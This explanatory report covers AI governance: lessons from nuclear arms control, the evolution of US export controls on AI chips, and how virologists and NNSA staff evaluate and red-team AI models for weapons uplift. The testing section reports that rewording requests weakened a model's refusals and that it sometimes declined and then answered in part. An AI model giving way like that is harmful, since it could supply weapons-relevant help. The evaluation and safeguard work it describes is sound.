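These are one specialist's judgements, but she consistently finds tools more feasible the less consent they need. Unfortunately, a cap on training runs would depend heavily on the hardware list. The database could only support the list, for instance by showing a large chip shipment that didn't appear in any declaration. Krawec recognises this, and recommends combining public information, voluntary disclosures and third-party checks, because the IAEA's strength lies in comparing different sources of information.

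### Forty-three works that use the nuclear analogy

Hatz (2025) reviews the wider literature in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched two databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the web for English-language works on AI governance that draw lessons from the nuclear field, then followed up their references. She sorted the 43 works she found into four groups by topic: the early history of a new technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

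Few of these authors want to copy a nuclear institution exactly. Most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits, and several propose combining features of different bodies. Hatz finds that authors use the analogy in three other ways. Some take concepts from it, such as deterrence. Others draw warnings from it. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Still others cite the history to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously and might do so again.

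Her central argument is that these uses don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. That is right as far as it goes, but it makes the analogy hard to fault, because the comparison counts as useful if a nuclear method works for AI and as a warning if it doesn't. Her selection also leans towards people who find the analogy helpful, because she left out works that discussed it without engaging enough with a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI. The review is a good guide to how researchers use the analogy, but negotiators can't use it to judge whether the lessons are correct.

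### The objections

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues against the analogy. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is in weapons. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, and according to the commentary, governments cannot control any ingredient of AI as tightly. Chips come closest, but they are reportedly smuggled to China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may eventually match the leading manufacturers. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

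AI's wide range of uses is less of a problem for a cap on the largest training runs, because the cap would leave most of those uses unaffected. The IAEA also already checks nuclear material that has peaceful uses. But the range of uses is still a problem at data centres, where the same chips can run both permitted and banned work.

Software presents a harder problem. Inspecting chips cannot recover a model's weights once someone has copied them. A cap on computation is meant to prevent a dangerous model from being built, but it will weaken as researchers learn to get the same results from fewer calculations. The parties would then have to keep lowering the cap, and each cut would make smaller hidden sites matter more. If the cap in the worked example fell to a tenth of its original level, the hidden site with 10,000 chips could reach it in less than ten months. Missile treaties also had to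 deal with new technology, but a slow amendment procedure would do more harm in an AI agreement.

The leading role of private firms seems a less serious problem. Fujimoto and Benz point out that companies are developing AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. But a state can bind companies through its own laws, and Daley's imagined agreement relies on this. Trade secrets are a bigger worry than private ownership. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly because of concerns about proprietary information.

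Panda wrote his *Foreign Affairs* essay with Christopher David LaRoche, a fellow in the same Carnegie programme. In a later podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), they argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Putting domestic governance first makes sense for verification, because a government can't credibly promise to cap training runs it has no legal power to stop.

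Fujimoto and Benz also raise the problem of measurement. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI researchers have no comparable test to show in advance that a model will not cause harm, and attempts to explain the inner workings of models haven't produced evidence that all experts would accept. This would make a treaty that allowed only "safe" models almost unworkable. A cap on training avoids the problem, since inspectors would count the calculations used in training rather than judge the finished model. Nuclear treaties have mostly worked in a similar way, by limiting numbers and types of weapons. But the number of calculations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

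AI Frontiers favors building on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These may well be better models for everyday uses of AI, but they are less helpful when one government expects another to cheat, which is the situation nuclear verification was designed for.

Daley questions whether states would want an AI agreement. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity, with both sides vulnerable and neither expecting to win. If a country believes that a lead in AI could give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to accept monitoring, and better verification can't make it want restraint. Daley also warns that fixing one verification problem can worsen another. For example, better analysis of chip records would catch more violations but would also reveal more of what a company was doing.

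### Which skills transfer

Skill in drafting definitions probably transfers best. A treaty negotiator may not know how developers train a model in stages, but will know to ask whether a company could split a banned activity into permitted parts. An engineer can then explain how a company might do that.

Experience in negotiating inspectors' access should also carry over. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements during the Cold War, until the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods. It proposes limiting data centre inspections to the largest clusters and designing them to protect trade secrets. People who have negotiated what inspectors may see and what the host may cover up have a clear advantage in negotiating such terms.

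The third useful habit is preparing before an agreement is politically possible. Panda and McKeon advise AI specialists to start the technical work now and assemble technical advisers, even if a deal looks unlikely. Early preparation matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because the parties may need chip features that engineers have to design years in advance. Some of the work will be wasted if no agreement follows.

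Skills in physical measurement carry over much less. An inspector who can recognise spent fuel by its blue glow has no similar way to recognise a banned training run. Nuclear training also doesn't teach how to secure a chip against tampering or judge what a model can do. The strategic balance behind the old treaties may not exist between AI powers. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in research on arms control for military AI, partly because existing methods aren't ready for it.

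Panda and McKeon end by proposing an "expert verification exchange". The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on monitoring nuclear tests, is an encouraging precedent. According to Steiger's *Joint Verification Experiment* (2019), Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation, said that its main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists, rather than the monitoring procedures. He may have been inclined to praise his own project, but it is still striking that he valued the contact above the technical work. For an AI exchange to provide similar contact, it will need Chinese chip engineers as well as American arms control experts.

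## How did export control officials come to work on AI chips?

Most export control officials who work on AI chips probably already had their jobs in October 2022, when the United States added advanced chips to the list of goods they license. Chris McGuire, who helped shape the policy from the White House, had earlier worked on nuclear arms control.

### An old instrument with a new target

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List, and exporters need a licence to supply the organisations on it. In 2015 BIS added four Chinese organisations for their involvement with supercomputers that it believed China was using in nuclear explosive activities, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). This was ordinary nonproliferation work, in which officials identified a weapons programme and tried to cut off its supplies.

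The October 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 listed Chinese organisations, including those four. It also required a licence to send any sufficiently powerful chip to any buyer in China, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. The rule also covered some chips made abroad with American technology.

Older controls on Americans' help with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons generally applied only if the person knew about the weapons use. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China mixes civilian and military research so thoroughly that sellers often can't tell who will use a product or for what purpose. A limit based on a chip's performance avoids this problem because nobody has to know what the buyer intends.

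BIS gave nuclear weapons design and missile development as reasons for the rule, but it also mentioned military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Its formal reason for controlling the chips was "regional stability", not nuclear nonproliferation. BIS therefore used nonproliferation tools for a wider purpose. The United States imposed the rule without waiting for other countries to agree.

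### Nvidia's A100 and the line at 4,800

A chip had to meet two tests to need a licence under the 2022 rule. It had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, and it needed a processing score of at least 4,800:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's A100 was then a standard chip for training large AI models. It could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia's published specifications, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4% above the threshold. Its transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both tests.

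Nvidia then made a version for China called the A800, with the same computing speed but a transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 still scored 4,992, but Nvidia could sell it without a licence because it no longer met the first test. Slower connections do hinder training, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the original rule were nearly as good for training AI models as those it had restricted.

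The 2023 revision dropped the transfer test, so the A800's score alone was enough to bring it under export controls. BIS also explained the calculation more carefully, because companies had pointed out that it could be done in several ways. For example, the score must exclude the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data. Nvidia also advertised a figure for the A100 that included this extra speed, 624 trillion operations, which would have doubled the chip's score.

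BIS also had to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones. It added a second measure:

performance density = score ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.04. Suppose a company split the design into two chips, each with half the area and computing power. Each would score 2,496, far below 4,800, and a customer could buy twice as many. But the density would still be 6.04, and the 2023 rule also covers data centre chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The company would have to split the design into four to get below 1,600, and its customers would then have four times as many chips to connect.

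BIS also set a lower tier of controls, starting at a score of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, reportedly scored 2,368.

Writing this kind of entry is familiar work for export control officials. The same control list covers certain single-shot capacitors, which need a licence only if they reach all three limits, for voltage, energy density and total energy. An experienced drafter would ask how a manufacturer might redesign a product to fall just below a limit. But it takes a chip engineer to judge how much a slower connection would hurt training, or whether splitting a chip in two is practical.

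The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) got some of this knowledge from its technical advisory committees, which give it access to industry expertise. BIS says it consulted them before the 2022 rule and "extensively" when revising the chip limits. That was sensible, although chip companies have an interest in where the limits fall.

BIS's staff seem to have found the subject difficult at first. One commenter wrote that only the few people with expertise in both export law and semiconductors could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations anyway. Another commenter said that BIS hadn't seemed ready to advise the public on the rule. BIS replied that it had trained the staff who dealt with the public, held a briefing and published answers to common questions.

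### The rules in December 2026

The US government has dropped some of the export controls it has introduced since 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have extended licensing from chips to the weights of certain advanced AI models, which are files that people can copy. The Trump administration declined to enforce the framework, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

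In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on sales to China, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 based on its published specifications. That is more than three times the score of the A100, which BIS would normally have refused to license for China in 2022.

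Applicants must have an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment, and they must show that the sale won't delay American orders. Total shipments of the product to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again, this time for chips that Chinese companies use remotely. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Existing data centres above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

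The politics around this rule were unusual. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. If that is right, BIS's licensing staff must apply a major chip rule that people outside the bureau wrote.

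### The people behind the controls

McGuire also worked on chip controls at the NSC, where he was deputy senior director for technology and national security from 2022 to 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire*. According to his biography, he crafted and implemented the Biden administration's technology protection strategy, including all its semiconductor export controls. Official biographies tend to overstate a person's role, and many people work on rules this complicated, but his role was clearly central.

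Earlier in his government career, he was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russia nuclear weapons and arms control policy, though the biography doesn't give dates for that job. He had also worked on AI before the chip rules existed, as director for research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which finished its work in 2021. He is now a senior fellow for China and emerging technologies at the Council, a think tank.

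He moved fully from arms control into technology policy, though the move probably began before 2022. It's harder to say how much his nuclear experience helped. Working on Russian nuclear forces should have accustomed him to judging how a rival government might respond to restrictions, but it would not have taught him how chips exchange data. His time at the AI commission was probably better preparation for the technical side.

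BIS seems to have assigned AI chips to existing offices. The 2022 rule directed licensing questions to Eileen Albanese, director of the office for national security and technology transfer controls. The 2023 revision named Aaron Amundson, director of the information technology controls division. Neither title includes AI. The titles don't show what either official had worked on before, but they are more consistent with officials adding AI chips to their existing work than with officials moving into a new field.

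Ian Stewart, who runs the James Martin Center's Washington office, took up AI while working outside government. By late 2023, he had examined what AI would mean for strategic trade controls, according to the center. He had also led projects on how China and Russia use machine learning in military programmes, partly from an export control perspective.

### Licences, lists and inspections

Licensing procedures carried over to AI chips most easily. Officials could use the same forms, deadlines and reviews by other departments that they used for machine tools or chemicals. But they had to answer different questions. To license Nvidia's H200 chip, an officer may have to judge whether the sale would use factory capacity that American customers need, and experience with missile parts is little help in judging that.

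The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked for more technical staff. Its 2026 budget request included 19 posts for specialised engineers (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). Its 2027 request includes 38 engineers, who would help decide licence questions and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

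Entity listing, which restricts exports to named organisations, was a weaker fit. It works when a weapons programme buys through a few known institutes, but a company that wants AI chips can buy them through a foreign subsidiary. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by requiring licences for exports to firms headquartered in China, including their foreign subsidiaries. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, May 2026) restated the requirement, which suggests that some exporters had missed or ignored it.

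End-use checks only partly carried over to AI chips. An officer who visits a data centre in Malaysia can count the servers and compare them with the licence, which should catch a company that has resold them. But the count won't reveal that a customer in Shanghai is using the servers remotely, because the servers are all still there.

The remote access rule deals with this by returning to the older nonproliferation approach, where whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what it knows about the end use. The rule will probably work best with large cloud companies that keep good customer records, and less well with smugglers' front companies, which won't admit what they know.

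### Do the controls work?

BIS received 43 relevant sets of comments on the 2022 rule, and several predicted that it would harm American companies. One commenter argued that foreign manufacturers would remove American parts from their products to escape US jurisdiction. Another wanted BIS to license civilian sales if allies refused to adopt similar controls and foreign substitutes were readily available. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign companies, including Chinese ones, would take the sales American companies lost.

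BIS shared the concern about acting alone and said it was watching for signs that companies were designing American technology out of their products. But it refused to narrow the controls on foreign-made goods. It also defended imposing the rule quickly, because a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

The stockpiling argument is convincing. BIS's answer on substitutes is weaker, because BIS promises to keep watching without saying how much lost business would make it change course. The cost to industry may now be larger. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that is intended, however, because the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting these chips.

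Other critics think the controls fail because too many chips get through. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, which would be around a million chips if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If that estimate is even roughly correct, enforcement has seriously failed. The controls may still have had an effect, because Chinese companies might have bought many more chips without them.

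Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the bureau's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler added, in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), that its agents had helped obtain an indictment of three people over an alleged multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. The rise in penalties means BIS is catching more violations or punishing them more heavily, but it doesn't measure the share BIS misses. Lawmakers are also asking whether officials mishandled a chip diversion investigation in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

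The gap in controls on remote access is harder to excuse. A shortage of expertise can't be the whole explanation, because BIS knew about the problem. One comment on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could get round it by renting computers in other countries. BIS replied in October 2023 that it was also concerned, and asked for suggestions. The licence requirement for data centres came three years later.

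### Did chips crowd out older controls?

BIS has had to fit chip work into a small bureau that also controls nuclear, missile and chemical goods. GAO counted its posts from 2013 to 2024, and the administration has asked Congress for many more in 2027:

| BIS posts | 2013 | 2024 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and policy | 217 | 218 | 38 more |
| Enforcement | 171 | 247 | 669 |
| Office for technology supply chains | None | About 104 | No increase |
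| Whole bureau | 403 | 585 | 1,077 |

Most of the growth up to 2024 was in the newest office, which deals with foreign technology inside the United States and is currently working on rules for internet-connected cars. BIS spent most of its extra money from 2022 and 2023 on that office and on controls against Russia. The licensing branch therefore took on chips with almost no additional posts, so it is plausible that other work suffered.

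Enforcement staff may have faced harder choices. Kessler said they had more cases and leads than they could handle and that their unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The 2027 request would slightly more than double its 299 posts. The four cases he described involved chipmaking equipment, chip design software, microelectronics and AI servers. None involved nuclear, missile or chemical goods, but he had good reason to choose those examples because the hearing was partly about an AI arms race.

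The administration wants $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Congress may not provide all of it. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million and the enacted budget was $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

The average license application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a July letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026). BIS also processed 20% fewer applications than in earlier years. The timing suggests that chips aren't the main cause, because the chip controls were already in force throughout 2023, when licensing was faster.

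The loss of experienced managers is at least as likely an explanation. Most of BIS's senior leaders were reportedly forced into early retirement in the first two months of the Trump administration, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025). The Senate letter also cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, which could result from a political decision rather than a staff shortage.

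Chip licences are probably a small part of the caseload. BIS expected its January 2026 policy to add about 100 applications a year to the roughly 30,500 it already received, an increase of around 0.3%. Each of these could take much longer than a normal application, though, because officials have to examine supply figures, testing arrangements and lists of remote users.

The available figures can't show whether chips took BIS staff away from older controls. Measuring this would require the hours staff spent on nuclear, missile and chemical goods before and after October 2022. Waiting times and end-use checks for each type of goods would also help, but the published totals don't separate the types. BIS may not know the answer either. It last assessed how long tasks took across the bureau in 2016, and GAO found that the employees associated with that assessment had since left.

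## How did biosecurity and weapons experts come to test AI models?

Export controls on chips can slow the training of a powerful model, but they don't affect what a finished model tells its users. AI companies therefore had to find out whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a weapon, and few programmers can judge that. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Boston, set up its AI group because the leading developers wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology, according to Donoughe and Mueller's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*.

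A company can hire a virologist, but much of what a nuclear weapons designer knows is classified, so company staff may not be able to tell whether a model's answer is correct. Most people with that knowledge work for governments. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. Two months later President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

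American testing is still voluntary. By June 2026 President Trump had signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, according to an Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models but depends on the companies for access. In September the White House asked for an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

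The European Commission hired outside testers. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would work on biological threat tests for the EU's AI Office for three years. It had already won a contract from the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### How experts build a test

Experts begin with a threat model, which describes who might misuse an AI model and where they would get stuck without help. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, sorted possible attackers into five types: novice individuals, highly capable individuals, and three types of group of increasing capability. Richard Moulange, who co-wrote it, described the scheme in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit.

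The experts then write questions or tasks about the difficult steps. For one of its tests, Meta worked with the firm Frontier Design Group and other outside specialists, who identified complex laboratory workflows and the knowledge they require. The resulting test has 200 questions with one right answer and 100 with several, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

Testers need human scores to interpret a model's score. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI chatbots and colleagues. Meta used the median score of expert biologists on questions in their own areas as a baseline, which was 33% on a test of molecular biology. Its Code World Model scored about the same. Meta also compared Code World Model with open models of similar ability, to see whether it would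 give people abilities they couldn't already get from models they could download.

Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. The novice study counted a refusal as zero on one set of tasks, so a low score could mean that a model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters, and SecureBio also reported separate scores for the questions that models answered. On one test about dangerous pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest.

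Some experts test models by talking to them. Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours talking to GPT-5.5. They found that it usually gave only general advice on risky subjects, but rewording a request could weaken its refusals. Sometimes it declined and then gave part of the answer anyway, which an automatic count of refusals could easily miss.

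Experts also advise on whether models' safeguards are good enough. SecureBio wrote 542 prompts, including some it thinks a model should refuse and others it thinks a model should answer. Deciding which ones a model should refuse requires a biologist's judgement, because a dangerous question can look much like a student's. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

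### Virologists against the models

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. Biologists often learn this skill from colleagues rather than textbooks, and many experts had expected the lack of such tacit knowledge to stop amateurs from making biological weapons.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the group built its virology test. Staff recruited virologists by email and at a conference, and 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio threw out any that non-experts could answer with a web search, along with a small amount of material it thought too hazardous. It kept 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

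Virologists then answered questions in the specialties they had named as their strongest, and on average got 22.1% right. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, got 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist.

Later models have done better still:

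| Who took the test | Score | Share of virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | About 54% | All |

The virologists' score looks worse than it is. According to Moulange, a question often lists about ten possible answers, of which one to five are right, and nobody gets the mark without identifying all of them. Suppose that a virologist judges each of ten answers correctly 86% of the time, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of getting the whole question right is then:

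0.86^10 ≈ 0.22

At 94% accuracy on each answer, the chance of getting all ten right rises to 0.94^10, or about 0.54, which is GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The model's lead is real, but most of it could come from a small advantage on each answer.

SecureBio's explanation is that the answer key represents what a few virologists agreed on, and that models are good at finding the consensus because they were trained on the writing of so many specialists. Moulange says teams of experts scored about 40%, which fits this explanation, since a team can also correct one member's odd opinion. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, so some answers marked wrong may be right.

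The test doesn't show that a person with a chatbot could carry out the work. It can't measure hands-on skills such as pipetting, and all of its questions are about standard methods that scientists routinely use for good purposes. SecureBio asked some of the participants whether they used AI models in their own work, and all said no, though that may well have changed since.

Models that anyone can download have now reached similar scores. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI, scored 52% on the text-only questions, against 21.1% for experts, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection AI trained Beam to refuse harmful requests, and reports that the model refused or redirected 88.9% of them across all types of harm. But a company can't put a filter between a user and a model that runs on the user's own computers. An expert's advice on safeguards is therefore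 less useful for an open model than for one that stays on the developer's servers.

Testers are also running out of questions that are hard for models. When Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, models already scored close to the maximum on most of them, though not on the virology test. SecureBio has since written a harder test, World Class Biology, about things that only a handful of specialists know. Experts score under 15% on it, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%.

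Seth Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group until this year, points out that experts can't write a reliable answer key once models know more than they do. One solution is to ask a model to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done yet, and then run the experiment. That would still take biologists, but they would spend more time in the lab and less time writing questions. This method wouldn't work well for judging a new theory or research idea, whose value may take years to become clear.

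### A classifier for nuclear conversations

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile. Working in a secure environment, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's model, Claude. Axios reported during the first pilot that the partners weren't disclosing their findings.

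Anthropic and NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations by type, as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to 21 August 2025. According to Anthropic, NNSA supplied a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, written so that people without access to secret information could read it, and Anthropic's staff turned the list into the classifier.

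NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had promised its users privacy, so neither could show the other everything. Instead, Anthropic took some example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more to use as a test (300, according to CDO Magazine, 2025). Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which is the source of the 96% accuracy that Anthropic announced. Since there were no false alarms, the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must all have been missed threats. They made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts, so it is possible to work out how much of the test set was concerning:

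0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

Out of 300 prompts, that would be about 220 concerning ones and 80 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to rule out a problem with false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no errors on 80 of them. If 100,000 people asked Claude about nuclear topics and ten of them wanted to build a weapon, the same classifier would catch nine or ten of the ten, but it would also flag about 1,000 other people, whose conversations someone would have to review.

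Biosecurity experts have seen false alarms damage trust in BioWatch, an American system for detecting biological attacks on cities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) recounts that the system often mistook natural microbes for weapons.

When Anthropic began using the classifier on some of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, although they were using deliberately alarming prompts that a careful spy would avoid.

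Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, has a more basic objection. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. According to the institute, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as security theatre. She says a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

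In its case for the classifier, Anthropic argues that the physics of reactors can also be misused for weapons, so a model might give dangerous help without having seen a classified document. SecureBio's virology results make this more plausible, because models seem to have done well by combining scattered unclassified information. The classifier also examines what the user is looking for, so it could alert Anthropic to a would-be bomb maker even if Claude couldn't give them useful help.

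Khlaaf is right that the classifier's 96% accuracy at spotting nuclear conversations doesn't show that Claude was ever dangerous. NNSA's red-teamers probably know whether it was, but they have good reason not to publish the answer. Outsiders therefore have to trust the two organisations that built the classifier.

The partnership also depended on politics. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The company had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A week later the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem 2026). A company that lost access to NNSA could not replace it with a private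 firm, as it could replace one virologist with another.

### The people who do the testing

Jasper Götting trained as a virologist and worked on equipment for preventing pandemics. He joined SecureBio in spring 2024 to help lead the virology test, and became director of its AI group in 2026. He has moved fully from biosecurity into AI, though his aim is still to prevent pandemics.

Donoughe, his predecessor, had been a research biologist for 16 years, studying evolution and cells. He was a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago when SecureBio's Ben Mueller met him in February 2024. He hadn't been working in biosecurity, so the field probably lost nothing when he started testing AI models. In 2026 he left for RAND, an American research institute, to work on AI safety and biosecurity, with a focus on preparing for emergencies. He still advises SecureBio.

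Their senior colleagues also have mixed backgrounds. Andrew Liu, who heads applied research, had worked on two ordinary biosecurity subjects, tracing engineered organisms to their makers and screening DNA orders. Jon Sanders, who heads foundational research, had built deep-ocean sampling equipment and studied the microbes of exotic animals. According to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), the group tripled its headcount in 2025, but it was adding software engineers and policy staff as well as virologists. Its growth is therefore a poor measure of how many people left biosecurity.

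Moulange was able to work on AI while staying in biosecurity. He has a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning for biostatistics, and was CLTR's AI–biosecurity policy manager when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2026. He had been a student fairly recently, so he is closer to someone who entered the field early in their career than to an established specialist who changed fields. People in this small community also work on biological threats that don't come from AI. James Smith, a former colleague of Moulange's at CLTR, now leads work on mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them.

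Individual biosecurity staff are harder to trace at the British institute and the AI companies. The institute has contributed to biological testing partly through Inspect, a free software framework that both SecureBio and the novice study used to run their tests. Anthropic has a Safeguards team and a Frontier Red Team, and OpenAI has a Preparedness Team that works with SecureBio. The team names don't show how many members came from biosecurity, or whether they left other biosecurity work to join.

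Many of the experts who worked on the tests didn't need to change jobs. The 68 virologists who wrote questions for SecureBio contributed about seven each, which is a few days' work at most. NNSA's red-teamers did their testing as government employees. Companies can therefore get a lot of expert help without hiring the experts, although someone still has to recruit them, check their work and turn it into a test.

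It is reasonable to question SecureBio's independence, because it needs the companies' cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, supported the virology test, and OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio says it kept control of its methods. It also published a finding that was probably unwelcome to OpenAI, that the model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts.

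### Novices, specialists and the people in between

Moulange thinks the companies have focused their tests on the wrong users. Many of their safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, have concentrated on uplift for novices, meaning the ability they gain from an AI model beyond what other tools would give them. The companies argued that novices would benefit first because they have the most to learn. Moulange suspects that novices were also the easiest group to study, since undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit.

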